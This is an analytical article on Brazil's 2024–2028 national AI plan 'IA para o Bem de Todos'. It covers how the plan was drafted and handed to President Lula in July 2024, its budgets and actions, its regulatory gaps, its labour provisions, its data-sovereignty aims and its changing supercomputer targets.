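# The presentation of Brazil's AI plan "IA para o Bem de Todos" in July 2024

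## What was handed to the president on 30 July 2024, and what standing it had

The Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial, or PBIA), titled "IA para o Bem de Todos" (AI for the Good of All), is the federal government's AI programme for 2024 to 2028. It covers computing infrastructure, training, public services, business innovation and support for regulation, with R$23.03 billion in planned spending and credit. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva received it in Brasília on 30 July 2024, at the opening of the 5th National Conference on Science, Technology and Innovation (the Conference). It was in the form of a slide document (the July text), Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia's *IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024), with the date 29 July and the words "Proposta de Plano" (proposed plan) on its cover.

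The National Council of Science and Technology (the Council), the body behind the plan, advises the president on science policy. The president chairs it and the science minister is its vice-president. Ministries, scientific and university associations and business hold the other seats. The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI), under Luciana Santos, runs the Council's office and coordinated the plan. Much of the money was to come from the National Fund for Scientific and Technological Development (FNDCT), the federal government's main means of investing in research. The fund draws on revenues from companies in 14 sectors and provides grants and loans.

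The presidency convened the Conference, the first in 14 years, to collect advice for a ten-year national science plan. Marques and Schmidt (2024), in *Pensamento coletivo*, counted just over 2,500 participants, in person and online, between 30 July and 1 August, after 221 preparatory events around the country. Participants made recommendations, and MCTI would then decide what to do with them. The Conference could therefore give the AI plan an audience but could not put it into force.

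Brazil already had an AI strategy, the Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial (EBIA) of 2021. According to Senado Federal's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), a work plan of the Senate science committee, the strategy had nine themes, including education, the workforce, public security, legislation and the use of AI in government. MCTI lists initiatives under the strategy, including start-up programmes and AI research centres.

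### Four months of drafting

The new plan began at a Council meeting in March 2024, when Lula asked the members for something feasible that Brazil could show the world as a "genuinely Guarani" AI policy, as Jornal da Chapada (2024) reported the day before the handover. The Guarani are an indigenous people, and Lula added that the policy could just as well be Yanomami, provided the intelligence was Brazil's own. Luis Fernandes, MCTI's executive secretary, remembered the word as "tupiniquim", a colloquial term for home-grown that also comes from the name of an indigenous people, when he told senators the story as acting minister in October 2025 (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2025). He said Lula also set the deadline, telling the Council to present its proposal at the Conference.

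That left about four months. In the July text, the Council calls the process "highly participatory and inclusive" and lists two working meetings of the Council, 38 documents from its members with more than 300 proposals, six workshops with 300 participants, 117 institutions represented, and more than 30 bilateral meetings. The workshops brought together Council members, specialists, public IT bodies, companies, civil society, federal ministries and regulators. This is a respectable amount of consultation for four months, but it was with institutions, and the list includes no open public comment period. The plan does include a digital platform for public participation in AI decisions, but it was among the actions that had no funding source yet.

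The figures vary slightly between sources. In a later set of slides, *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, Hugo Valadares, a director at MCTI, gave 22 documents and 289 proposals but kept the 300 participants and 117 institutions. The lower count may be left over from an earlier draft. The slides also name Spain and China as partners for developing AI processors. A week before the Conference, a Council member had asked the drafters to widen or remove that detail, and it does not appear in the July text.

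Lula said at the ceremony that Brazilian scientists had created the document, and the government's G20 website repeated this. Scientists did take part, but Fernandes, the ministry's second-in-command, coordinated the drafting, according to Marques and Schmidt, and ministries supplied many of the actions. Santos was at once science minister, vice-president of the Council and general coordinator of the Conference (Eloi, Silva and colleagues, 2025, *Participação do CCT na 5ª Conferência Nacional de Ciência, Tecnologia e Inovação*). Lula received the proposal from a council that he chairs. An official of his office told the Council that he had already shown great enthusiasm for the plan on 19 July, at a meeting with unions and with quilombola and indigenous communities. The handover is more accurately described as one part of the executive passing its work to another, with outside advice attached,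 than as scientists petitioning the state.

### The draft of 23 July and what changed in six days

Santos presented the then-latest draft to the Council on 23 July. Vice-President Geraldo Alckmin attended, along with representatives of more than a dozen ministries, the Brazilian Academy of Sciences, the Brazilian Society for the Advancement of Science, university associations and industry. The minutes, published by the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia (2024), list the number of actions in each of the draft's five parts, which the plan calls axes. The draft had 62 actions in total, and six days later the number had fallen to 54.

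| Axis | Draft of 23 July | July text | Listed apart, no budget source yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure and development of AI | 15 | 13 | 3 |
| 2. Dissemination, education and training | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| 3. AI for better public services | 14 | 19 | 0 |
| 4. AI for business innovation | 12 | 9 | 1 |
| 5. Support for regulation and governance | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 54 | 8 |

The drafters must have merged, split and dropped some actions as well as moving eight unfunded ones onto a waiting list. The totals in the last column don't show this, because 54 and 8 make 62, but the rows do. The training axis lost six actions, only four of which could have gone to the waiting list, and the public services axis grew by five. The minutes do not trace these changes. The growth in public services may partly reflect how finely one ministry divided its work, since the Ministry of Management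 is a named funder of 14 of the 19 actions there, two of them worth only R$4 million each.

Most of the comments on 23 July were friendly, and several did little more than offer congratulations, but some asked for changes. Hugo Torres do Val, for the Ministry of Planning and Budget, called it crucial to present the actions and goals realistically, with their budget details. He and Jorge Audy, for the community universities, both wanted a better name than "pilot actions" for the short-term projects. Audy also asked the drafters to rename the fourth axis simply "AI for Innovation", so as not to suggest that only companies innovate, and either to mention other partner countries besides Spain and China or to name none. The foreign ministry found international cooperation hard to see in the draft, especially with Latin America and the Caribbean. Sandra Goulart Almeida, of the Federal University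 of Minas Gerais, doubted the need for new undergraduate degrees devoted only to AI. Emmanuel Tourinho, for the federal universities, wanted the plan to cover the increasingly precarious workforce on which AI development depends. Two members objected to creating new councils when the existing one could do the work. Santos closed the meeting by giving everyone until noon on 25 July to send in comments.

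The drafters accepted some of these requests. They changed "pilot actions" to "immediate-impact actions", removed the names of Spain and China, and changed the title of the fifth axis from regulation to support for regulation. The July text also has two actions for joint work with Latin America, the Caribbean and Africa, though the minutes do not show whether these were new. The drafters did not adopt other requests. The fourth axis is still "AI for Business Innovation", and the plan still calls for at least 5,000 places on AI degree courses and a new Superior Council, with an executive committee and thematic chambers beneath it.

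The planning ministry got perhaps half of what it wanted. Each structuring action has an estimated budget and a funding source, and the Council listed unfunded ideas separately. The goals are more uneven. Five actions, with a combined budget of about R$3.6 billion, have no target beyond a note that each agency will set its own. Another goal is to raise the share of Brazilians who say they understand AI well to 85 percent in two years, which is precise but hardly as realistic as Torres do Val had asked for.

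### What the July text contains

The Council divided the plan into two kinds of action that differ in size, maturity and time scale. The 31 immediate-impact actions are projects already under way or about to start, each aimed at one specific problem. Thirteen are in health, six in education, six in industry, commerce and services, and the remaining six in agriculture, the environment, social development and public administration. Many are small, such as a chatbot budgeted at R$200,000 and due in 20 Brazilian consulates by December 2024, and an internal coding assistant for software developers at Caixa Econômica Federal, a state bank. A legal research robot was already on sale. Ten more immediate-impact projects, including an AI system for reading scans in federal hospitals, were waiting for a budget source.

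The 54 structuring actions make up the rest of the plan and nearly all of its cost. For each action, the Council gives the problem, a definition, goals with deadlines, a budget and a source of funds. Their budgets range from R$500,000 for a set of guides to responsible AI to R$9.1 billion for a line of industrial finance, so the number of actions in an axis is a poor measure of its budget. The Council expected the actions to have effects in the medium to long term.

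The government's own publicity confused the long-term actions with the quick projects on the first day. gov.br's *Brasil launches a USD 4 billion plan for AI and prepares global action* (2024), published on the G20 website for foreign readers, wrongly said that the plan had 54 measures with "an immediate impact over the next four years". The 54 are the long-term actions, and the article omits the 31 quick projects.

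### The ceremony, and whether Lula signed anything

The Council approved the text on Monday 29 July, and Lula received it the next day in front of about 1,200 people, with ministers and heads of public bodies present. At the opening session, Sergio Rezende, a former science minister and the Conference's secretary-general, proposed new levies to fund research. Santos called the plan bold and viable. Lula called it a milestone, said Brazil had to learn to fly, and spoke at some length about the government's scattered databases. *Governo mira a independência tecnológica com o Plano Nacional de Inteligência Artificial*, published by Serpro, has the fullest account of his remarks. Serpro is the federal data-processing company, and its president, Alexandre Amorim, sat on the platform.

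Sources have used four words with different meanings for what happened. "Proposal" is the word on the cover, and La Nación's *Brasil prevé invertir USD 4.000 millones en plan de inteligencia artificial* also used it, reporting that the project had been "presented" to Lula. "Approved" is accurate for 29 July, but an advisory council gave that approval, and its vote settled what the president would be advised to do. "Launched" is the most common word. Marques and Schmidt used it, as did UNCTAD's *Launches the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan 2024-2028* (2024), an entry in the UN trade body's register of investment measures, and the Senate committee used it a year later. The G20 website combined it with "proposal", describing Brazil as "launching the proposal". "Launched" is a fair description of a public event, but it does not indicate legal effect.

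The plan could be called "adopted" only if someone with the power to bind the government had acted to adopt it. Jornal da Chapada, citing the news site Metrópoles, reported on 29 July that Lula would sign a presidential decree with the policy's guidelines at the ceremony, but it seems he did not. Neither Serpro nor gov.br mentioned a signature, and it would be odd to leave out a decree in reports that otherwise quote the speeches closely. Lula also promised to take the proposal to his ministers the following week and "make decisions to make it happen", which suggests that the policy was still to be decided. On 12 September, MCTI's digital secretariat, SETAD, was still using the slide with "Proposta de Plano" on it, in *PD&I no contexto do PBIA e Ações em curso para fortalecer IA* (2024). This evidence does not rule out a decree on 30 July, but it makes one unlikely.

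### From proposal to working policy

It is unclear whether the ministers met on the plan the following week. Fernandes mentioned no such meeting when he recounted the plan's history to the Senate in 2025. He said that once the plan was presented at the Conference, it became a public policy of the state, and the government set up a coordination group for it. He cited no decree or ordinance of adoption. His claim is weak as a statement of law, since presenting a document at a consultative conference binds nobody, but it is more defensible as a description of how the ministries behaved.

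They did act as though the plan was in force, well before anyone published a final version. The FNDCT gained a dedicated investment programme for AI, Programme 11, and by April 2025 a table on gov.br matched the plan's numbered actions to the fund's programmes. For example, it listed R$195 million in grants for the proposed national AI centre for industry. The Brazilian AI Observatory, which the July text had promised within 30 days, opened slightly late, in September 2024.

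Management went to a different body from the one the Council had proposed. According to Valadares, a working group under the interministerial digital committee, which Decree 12.308/2024 established, now runs the plan. It monitors progress, may propose adjustments, and reports once a year to the digital committee's executive and to the Council. The two members who had argued in July against creating more councils thus got much of what they wanted. But the Council had also proposed seats for business, academia and civil society on both the Superior Council and the executive committee. The 15 members of the working group listed on Valadares's slides are ministries and offices of the presidency, public funding agencies, a development bank, and Embrapii, an organisation that co-finances industrial research. They include no university, business association or civil society group. Outsiders can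 still influence the plan through the annual report to the Council, but they have no share in running it.

The final version came out in the first half of 2025. LNCC's *Final Version* (2025), a notice of 16 June from the national scientific computing laboratory, described it as recently published and coordinated by MCTI, with technical support from the Center for Management and Strategic Studies. The laboratory treated it as the same document that Lula had received the previous July, with the same R$23 billion. The main numbers were still unchanged in October 2025, when Fernandes again told senators that the plan had 54 actions and gave the same total for each axis.

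By then, the Senate science committee had chosen both the EBIA and the PBIA for a formal evaluation, with a vote on its report due by December 2025. In its work plan, the committee accepted that the government's AI initiatives were "true public policies", but it looked to Bill 2338/2023 for the foundations of a national AI policy. The Senate had passed this proposed AI law in December 2024, and it was waiting in the Chamber of Deputies. The committee wrote that every initiative under the PBIA would have to comply with the bill.

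## What "AI for the good of all" meant

The Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia put the question in the plan's title to itself on one slide of the July text: "What is an AI for the good of all?" Its answer has five parts:

- **Human-centred and accessible to all.** AI should respect dignity, social rights and cultural and regional diversity, value work and workers, and prevent inequality and discriminatory bias.
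- **Aimed at social, environmental and economic problems.** It should raise well-being and contribute to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.
- **Based on the right to development and national sovereignty.** It should promote technological autonomy and economic competitiveness.
- **Transparent, traceable and responsible.** It should guarantee privacy, data sovereignty, cybersecurity, consumer protection and copyright.
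- **Cooperative between countries.** Cooperation should be fair and mutually beneficial, and should protect democracy and the integrity of information.

The Council added ten premises for the plan. Six restate the definition: social well-being, technological and data sovereignty, environmental sustainability, diversity, international cooperation, and ethics and responsibility. The other four are about method: building national capabilities, alignment with government policy (above all Nova Indústria Brasil, the federal industrial policy), participatory governance, and flexibility. The well-being premise is phrased as a question, "How can AI improve people's lives?", and the plan left much of the answer to individual ministries.

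These goals can conflict, and the Council did not rank them. For example, the coding assistant for programmers at the state bank Caixa is GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft product, which may well raise productivity but does little for technological autonomy. The Council also listed seven existing company projects in education, social development and the environment as examples of useful AI in Brazil. Four of them involve OpenAI, including one that brings ChatGPT to low-income communities in Rio de Janeiro.

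### Which parts anyone could test

None of the five parts contains a number, a deadline or a responsible body. The part on transparency comes closest to a commitment, because an auditor could check whether a system records its decisions or protects personal data. But the Council named no standard for such a check and no consequence for failing it.

The plan's numerical targets are in its structuring actions, and they cover some parts of the definition better than others. Some of the most concrete targets are for sovereignty, including a world ranking for a supercomputer. For cooperation, the Council wanted 100 joint research projects with Latin America, the Caribbean and Africa by 2028. For privacy, it wanted federal bodies to raise their average score on a maturity index by two tenths by 2027. For environmental problems, it wanted a system that could forecast extreme weather up to 12 months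 ahead, to be ready within a year for R$15 million. This target is easy to test and sounds very optimistic.

The human-centred part is the vaguest. Several actions train people or teach them about AI, but none of the 54 defines how to measure discriminatory bias or sets a limit on it.

### How officials read the title

According to the minutes of the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia's meeting on 23 July, Flávio José Roman of the Attorney General's Office said the plan's name showed a concern with defending the democratic state and fundamental rights. He also said his office wanted AI to reduce litigation and the financial risk of court cases, and that such projects were investments, not spending.

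Those two aims can conflict. One immediate-impact action, worth R$3.3 million, is a system to manage lawsuits against the public health service, the SUS. Patients often sue the SUS for treatment it has not given them. A tool that prevents lawsuits could get patients their medicine sooner, or it could help the treasury pay for less of it. The Council listed both lower costs and finding alternative treatments among the project's purposes, but did not indicate which should come first.

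Other participants interpreted the title differently. Mônica Felts of the Ministry of Health spoke of making AI accessible to everyone and keeping health services affordable. Renato Janine Ribeiro, representing the Brazilian Society for the Advancement of Science, asked how the plan would reach ordinary people. He recommended looking at Estonia, where he said each citizen decides how to share their data. The July text includes a R$107 million action for sharing citizens' data between government agencies in line with the data protection law, but it does not offer citizens that kind of choice.

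### The 31 immediate-impact actions

The quick projects are a good test of the title because the Council described them as bringing direct benefits to their target population in priority areas. It put their total cost at R$435.04 million. Two of the 31 entries, both from Caixa, are yearly sums, with R$40 million a year until 2026 for housing-finance processing and R$1.2 million a year to help staff understand the bank's mortgage products. Counting each for three years gives R$123.6 million, which brings the sum of all the entries to the stated total.

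| Area | Actions | R$ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, commerce and services | 6 | 219.27 | 50.4% |
| Health | 13 | 97.46 | 22.4% |
| Agriculture | 2 | 85.70 | 19.7% |
| Education | 6 | 29.95 | 6.9% |
| Environment | 1 | 1.00 | 0.2% |
| Social development | 1 | 0.95 | 0.2% |
| Public administration | 2 | 0.70 | 0.2% |
| Total (after rounding) | 31 | 435.04 | 100% |

Half the money therefore goes to industry, commerce and services, nearly all of it to two projects. Caixa's housing-finance system gets R$120 million, and Take Blip, a company that makes customer-service chatbots for businesses, gets a loan of R$92.5 million. The next largest items are R$85 million for a chatbot that gives technical advice to 1.5 million farmers and R$60 million for faster diagnosis in public hospitals, starting with five of them. These four projects account for 82 percent of the budget, and the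 other 27 share the remaining R$77.5 million.

Some of the projects closest to the poorest Brazilians are among the cheapest. The only social development action is a platform to match people on the federal register of low-income families with courses, jobs and support for small businesses. The Council put its potential reach at 97 million people and its budget at R$950,000, or about one centavo per person. Software can be cheap to extend to new users, so a small budget doesn't rule out a large benefit, but this one would not pay for much of the training or business support that the platform is supposed to offer.

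Luciana Santos, the science minister, described the package as "31 actions in the public service" in an interview that Correio Braziliense (2024) printed on 3 August. She said they had been agreed with the ministries of health, education, labour, social development and agriculture, with the first deliveries due in December. Her description fits 17 of the 31, which ministries and federal agencies were to pay for from their own budgets, at a cost of R$202.4 million. Four more, worth R$125.8 million, belong to Caixa, a public bank. The remaining ten, worth R$106.9 million, are company projects with money from Finep, the federal innovation agency. They include a camera that estimates the weight of cattle, a legal research robot and a system to predict heart disease in customers of private health plans. The labour ministry's own quick project, a job-matching platform, was on the waiting list without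 a budget.

The interviewers also asked Santos which public services would benefit most. She chose health, but mostly talked about pharmaceutical ingredients, a Brazilian MRI scanner and a Covid-19 vaccine, none of which is among the plan's 13 health actions. Her example of how hard it is for a city to buy and distribute medicines was more relevant, since the plan includes a R$2.5 million system to support buying medicines.

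There is a reasonable case for counting the bank and company projects as common good. Caixa's housing system is meant to help settle the leftover balances that a public compensation fund guarantees on old housing-finance contracts. Its internal chatbot should let branch staff find rules faster while a customer waits. The R$92.5 million for Take Blip is a loan that the company has to repay, so it costs the public well below that amount. The Council's definition includes economic competitiveness, so it covers support for a technology company.

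This works better for Caixa than for Take Blip. The Council described the reach of Take Blip's chatbot project only as "in commercial use" and didn't say how many people it served, although it had promised measurable results for this group of actions. If shorter waiting times for a company's customers count as the good of all, almost any loan to a business software firm would qualify. Santos could have accurately called the package a mix of public services, bank modernisation and business finance.

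In February 2025, Eliana Azambuja, a coordinator at MCTI, said that companies, public bodies and Finep had financed the 31 actions and that all 31 were already in place. She was speaking at an event covered in Serpro's *IA em Ação promove debate sobre o Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*. For some of the actions, this can only have meant that work had begun. The July text allowed 36 months to develop a platform for detecting dementia and other diseases in older people, and less than seven months had passed.

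### Protection from harm

The fifth axis, on regulation and governance, received R$103.25 million, or 0.45 percent of the plan's R$23.03 billion. This share makes the neglect look somewhat worse than it was, because the public services axis has another R$41 million for privacy and information security and R$72 million for cybersecurity in government. Including these would bring the share to about 0.9 percent. Rules also cost far less than supercomputers, and a strict law could protect people well on a small budget. Whether any of the money would pay for enforcement matters more than the size of the share.

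When the title changed to "support" for regulation, the list of actions also became shorter. The minutes of 23 July highlight a method for assessing the risks of AI and regulatory sandboxes, which are arrangements for testing new products under a regulator's supervision. Neither is among the July text's five actions or on its list of actions waiting for funds. The drafters may have made the work on risk part of a new research centre.

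The five that remained produce research, advice and data:

| Action | Budget | Deadline in the July text |
|---|---|---|
| Guides to responsible AI | R$0.5 million | Ethics guide in 3 months, public-sector guide in 6 |
| National Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI | R$40 million | Open within 120 days, first study 6 months later |
| Brazilian AI Observatory | R$11.75 million | Launch in 30 days |
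| Research network on AI governance | R$26 million | 12 months |
| Network to support Brazil in international debates | R$25 million | 12 months |

The transparency centre, the most ambitious of these, was to study the risks, safety and reliability of AI systems and publish work on making algorithms transparent. The Council gave it no power to inspect a company's system or order changes. The Ministry of Justice was to pay for the guides, which would encourage responsible use but not require it. The observatory was to collect indicators on how Brazil develops and uses AI.

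The deadlines, counted from the handover, were the end of October 2024 for the ethics guide, late November for the centre and the end of January 2025 for the public-sector guide. The observatory opened slightly late. Some months after that, in April 2025, the funding table from gov.br still listed the guides and the centre as planned investments, with the FNDCT covering the centre's full R$40 million. The table lists budgets, not results, so it is not evidence of whether the guides or the centre were ready on time. It does show that the centre was still in the plan and that the observatory was no longer due to receive grants from the fund.

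### Labour

At the July meeting, Emmanuel Tourinho asked for the plan to cover the precarious workforce behind AI, people he described as being on the margins. He meant those whose work makes AI possible, rather than those who lose their jobs to it. This group includes people who label data and check the output of models, often for low piece rates.

The plan addresses his point in principle. The definition includes valuing workers, and the overall objective includes protecting them. But none of the 54 structuring actions deals with pay, contracts or conditions for this workforce. The labour measures are nearly all about skills, and they favour people who already have them. A R$600 million action tops up the salaries of 1,000 highly qualified AI professionals to keep them in Brazil, which comes to R$600,000 each if the whole budget goes to them. No action in the training axis has half as much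 money. Retraining for workers affected by automation was on the waiting list, with no funding source.

The government responded to worries about jobs with training. Santos told Correio Braziliense that AI would affect employment and that people therefore needed skills for the new AI industry. Azambuja acknowledged in 2025 that many people associate AI with fake news and lost jobs, and said the drafters had instead tried to think about how AI could solve national problems. Training is a sensible response to changing demand for skills, but it does not address Tourinho's concern about the terms on which people already work.

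### Bill 2338/2023

Congress was to make the binding rules. Santos said in the interview that she firmly believed regulation was needed, citing copyright, privacy and increasingly sophisticated fake news. But she described her ministry's role as giving technical advice on Bill 2338/2023, which Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco had written, while the government's political team handled negotiations. A good argument for this division of labour is that a spending plan cannot create penalties or new legal rights, while a law would bind private companies and future governments. It also meant that much of the protection in the Council's definition depended on a bill the Council did not control.

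Brasil de Fato reported in December 2024 that the National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta had resisted the bill, which senators were taking up again after a break of several months. By then the rapporteur had improved its provisions on labour rights, according to SEESP's *Nota Legislativa PL 2338 2023*, a briefing from the engineers' union in São Paulo. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December. It sorts AI tools into risk levels based on how they affect human life and fundamental rights, with different rules for each level (Brasil de Fato, 2024). The bill therefore included risk assessment, which the plan's drafters had dropped as a separate action.

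A special committee of the Chamber of Deputies held 12 public hearings on the bill between May and September 2025, according to the digital rights group Data Privacy Brasil (2025), but no vote followed. On 9 June 2026, Chamber president Hugo Motta said that the text was still in preparation and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026) reported that the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections.

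The copyright problem Santos had raised was also unresolved. According to Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026), Congress's advisory council on the media met on 3 August 2026 and discussed whether AI companies should pay journalists and other producers for the material their tools use. On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, now with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). More than two years after the launch, Brazil's general data protection law still covered personal data, but the country had no general AI law to back the Council's other promises.

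## Sovereignty: national data, a Portuguese language model and a supercomputer

The Council's definition of the good of all included national sovereignty, which was a major topic at the ceremony on 30 July. Lula had asked in March for a home-grown AI policy. He now asked why Brazil should wait for AI from China, the United States, South Korea or Japan when it could have its own, Benedito reported in the Reuters story *Brazil proposes $4 billion AI investment plan*. He wanted Brazilian AI to create income and jobs, and according to Macao News he promised that the Council's work would not "just sit in a drawer".

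His most specific complaint, as quoted by Serpro, was that the government possibly had the most important database in the country's history, but each agency kept its own part to itself. He said Brazil's AI had to begin with a national database, and the government needed a structure to compile all the data and make them available to Brazilian society.

Luciana Santos added that big technology companies coveted Brazil's data, and promised to integrate it in a sovereign national cloud "with Brazilian language". After the ceremony, Serpro's president, Alexandre Amorim, said the company already had such a cloud and could connect the scattered databases. This was partly a sales pitch, but under the July text Serpro was also one of the two state companies due to pay for the cloud. Fernandes, who had coordinated the drafting, gave a broader reason for the policy. He told the Conference that too much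 power, data and money in a few companies and countries could exclude much of humanity from the benefits of AI, as Marques and Schmidt reported.

### Three meanings of sovereignty

The speakers used "sovereignty" for at least three aims. The first is control over data, so that Brazilian public bodies decide where to keep it and who can see it. The second is the ability to build AI models and the machines that run them. The third and most demanding is independence from foreign suppliers, so that no company or government abroad can cut Brazil off or dictate terms. A country can achieve one of these aims without the others. For example, Serpro could keep tax records in Brasília on American-made servers, and a Brazilian laboratory could train an excellent Portuguese model on imported chips.

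Belli (2024) argued that the great majority of countries, especially in the Global South, lack AI sovereignty. He recommended that governments reduce their dependence while avoiding protectionism and continuing to cooperate. Ana Estela Haddad, the health ministry's digital secretary, took a similar view at the Senado Federal hearing in October 2025, saying the aim was to be able to develop and control strategic technologies without isolating Brazil from the world.

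In the July text, the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia proposed four main actions towards these aims:

| Action | Main aim | Budget | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign cloud | Control over data | R$1 billion | Move classified data to a government cloud by 2027 |
| Portuguese language model and national datasets | Ability to build | R$1.1 billion | A "robust" model in 12 months |
| AI supercomputer | Ability to build | R$1.8 billion | World's top five in 5 years |
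| Accelerator chips and supercomputer nodes | Independence from suppliers | R$765 million | Two partnerships in 12 months, chips in 24, two full racks in 36 |

Together they come to R$4.67 billion, about a fifth of the plan. Accelerators are chips specialised in the calculations that AI needs, and nodes are the individual computers that make up a supercomputer. These are probably the hardest items on the list to produce, since few companies can make competitive ones, yet they have the smallest budget. Their funding was also the least certain. In the April 2025 table from gov.br, FNDCT grants covered all R$1.8 billion for the supercomputer but only R$125 million for the chips and nodes. The other R$640 million would have to come from sources such as loans, companies and international organisations.

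The cloud action is narrower than what the speeches described. The Council defined a sovereign cloud as one managed by public bodies or state companies, and set no condition on who makes the servers or software. The action's target covers only officially classified information, which in Brazilian law means state secrets. It leaves out ordinary health, school and benefit records, which are presumably much of what Santos thought big tech coveted. The government could meet the target and still keep most of its personal data with foreign providers.

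Sergio Amadeu, a sociologist who studies digital technology, had raised this problem in a March 2024 article published by IHU (2024). He agreed with Lula's request to Brazilian scientists but said the president had left out the "colossal" transfer of public data to big tech. The July text only partly addresses his criticism.

### Foreign tools in the plan

Besides the ChatGPT project in Rio, the Council's examples involving OpenAI were support for education start-ups with the Lemann Foundation, work against disinformation with two Brazilian universities, and monitoring of the Amazon with the Federal University of Amazonas. The plan did not pay for any of them, but its budget included R$1.756 million for Caixa's GitHub Copilot.

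That is a tiny sum, and the Council said the quick projects relied mainly on existing technology. It would have made little sense for a bank trying to improve its software to refuse a useful coding tool until Brazil had its own. The Council also listed two Brazilian products, Maritaca AI's chatbot and NeuralMind's BERTimbau, a Portuguese language model. But none of the 54 structuring actions sets a rule for when a public body should choose a Brazilian product over a foreign one. Without such a rule, each agency can justify buying foreign products as practical, and dependence on them can grow while the government spends billions to reduce it.

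Foreign suppliers were still filling gaps in Brazil's computing capacity two years later. Gusmão (2026), in *Supercomputador da Intel reforça pesquisas de IA e clima na Ufam*, reported that MCTI had brokered the donation of an Intel machine with eight accelerators to the same Amazonas university. Although it uses Intel's chips, the machine adds to Brazil's ability to build AI and should help the university's researchers with work on climate, medicines and biodiversity.

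### Pooled data and privacy

The Council proposed linking agencies' databases so that citizens would not have to submit the same documents repeatedly, which it expected to save R$6 billion by 2026. This was more modest than Lula's request, which, taken literally, would mean one national database open to society. The Council also wanted a catalogue of 2,000 federal datasets by 2027 and R$258 million for a unified education database, with anonymised access for researchers and accredited users. Amorim also spoke of a platform for agencies to share data.

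Keeping records in a Brazilian state cloud limits what foreign companies can do with them, but this kind of sovereignty does not protect citizens' privacy from Brazilian agencies. The Estonian approach that Renato Janine Ribeiro had recommended would address this problem, but the Council left it out. Agencies have good reasons not to require individual consent, since a welfare agency has to check incomes and people who might fail the check could refuse. But without it, citizens depend on officials to limit the uses of their data.

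Those uses had widened by October 2025, when Fernandes told senators that the FNDCT had provided R$100 million that year to integrate public databases, and that the resulting infrastructure would make it possible to train AI models. Someone who gave the state their income details to claim a benefit may not have expected this use. Anonymisation would reduce the risk, but the Council specified it only for the education data.

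### How realistic was a top-five supercomputer?

The Council wanted an upgraded Santos Dumont to be among the five most powerful machines on the TOP500, a world ranking of supercomputers. In March 2024, Santos Dumont had 5.1 petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second), according to Pesquisa FAPESP (2024), the magazine of São Paulo's research foundation. The most powerful machine in Latin America was Pégaso, which the state-controlled oil company Petrobras had bought from the French firm Atos for R$300 million. With 21 petaflops, it ranked 45th in the world in November 2023.

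The leaders on the same list were far ahead, with 1,194 petaflops for Frontier, in the United States, and 442 for Japan's Fugaku, in fourth place, according to Pesquisa FAPESP. Brazil had nine machines on the list, six of them Petrobras's, and ranked 11th among countries. Santos Dumont was not included because the list accepts only machines whose nodes all have the same configuration, and it combined four different architectures, Pesquisa FAPESP explained. To reach the top five, an upgraded Santos Dumont would therefore have needed a uniform section powerful enough to qualify by itself.

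When the plan was launched, the Brazilian news site UOL reported that the top five machines had cost between R$877.9 million and R$3.3 billion, according to peq42's blog post *Brazilian government to spend 23 Billion in Infrastructure and A.I* (2024). The plan's R$1.8 billion was well within that range, so the goal was not absurd. At the price Petrobras had paid per petaflop, however, that sum would have bought only about 126 petaflops. Newer and larger machines deliver more computing power for the money, but other countries would also have bought newer machines by the target date of 2029.

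The next step, according to the same post, was an upgrade of 17 petaflops, less than Pégaso already had and about a twenty-sixth of Fugaku's capacity. The post called reaching the top five a "formidable challenge", which seems fair.

*Brazil Lays The Hardware Foundation For Its AI Ambitions*, from the specialist publication The Next Platform, judged the goal another way. It divided the combined supercomputing capacity of the United States and China by their combined GDP and applied the ratio to Brazil, which gave just under 400 petaflops for the whole country, public and private. A single machine in the top five would have been about enough to bring Brazil to that level. Brazil therefore had a good case for a much larger computer, regardless of its world ranking.

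### From the top five to the top ten

In October 2025, Fernandes told senators that the R$1.9 billion purchase was under way and that the machine would rank in the world's top five by current standards. On 20 August 2026, Lula instead announced a new machine for about R$1 billion in Macaíba, near Natal in the north-east, rather than an upgrade in Petrópolis. The government cited regional inequality and the area's renewable energy. According to *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* (Vilela, 2026), Santos expected it to be among the ten most powerful in the world, with 7,200 petaflops, compared with 27 for the Santos Dumont supercomputer.

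That comparison is probably misleading. AI can use less precise arithmetic than the TOP500 test requires, and chips do far more of these simpler calculations per second. A machine with 7,200 petaflops on the TOP500's measure would have scored six times as high as Frontier did in 2023, which is hardly plausible for R$1 billion. Lusa's *Brazil* (2026), a Portuguese news agency report, gave the goal more exactly as the top ten "for AI processing capacity". The government had thus lowered the target rank and changed the measure, so meeting the new goal would not fulfil the old one. AI capacity is arguably the better measure for a country that wants to train AI models.

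The supercomputer's supplier would very likely be foreign. Ayres reported for Reuters that officials expected the American chipmaker Nvidia to win the tender, and Santos had told a newspaper the same. Santos still presented the machine as a way to reduce dependence, because 60 percent of Brazil's AI processing took place abroad. Her argument holds for where the computing takes place but not for where the chips come from.

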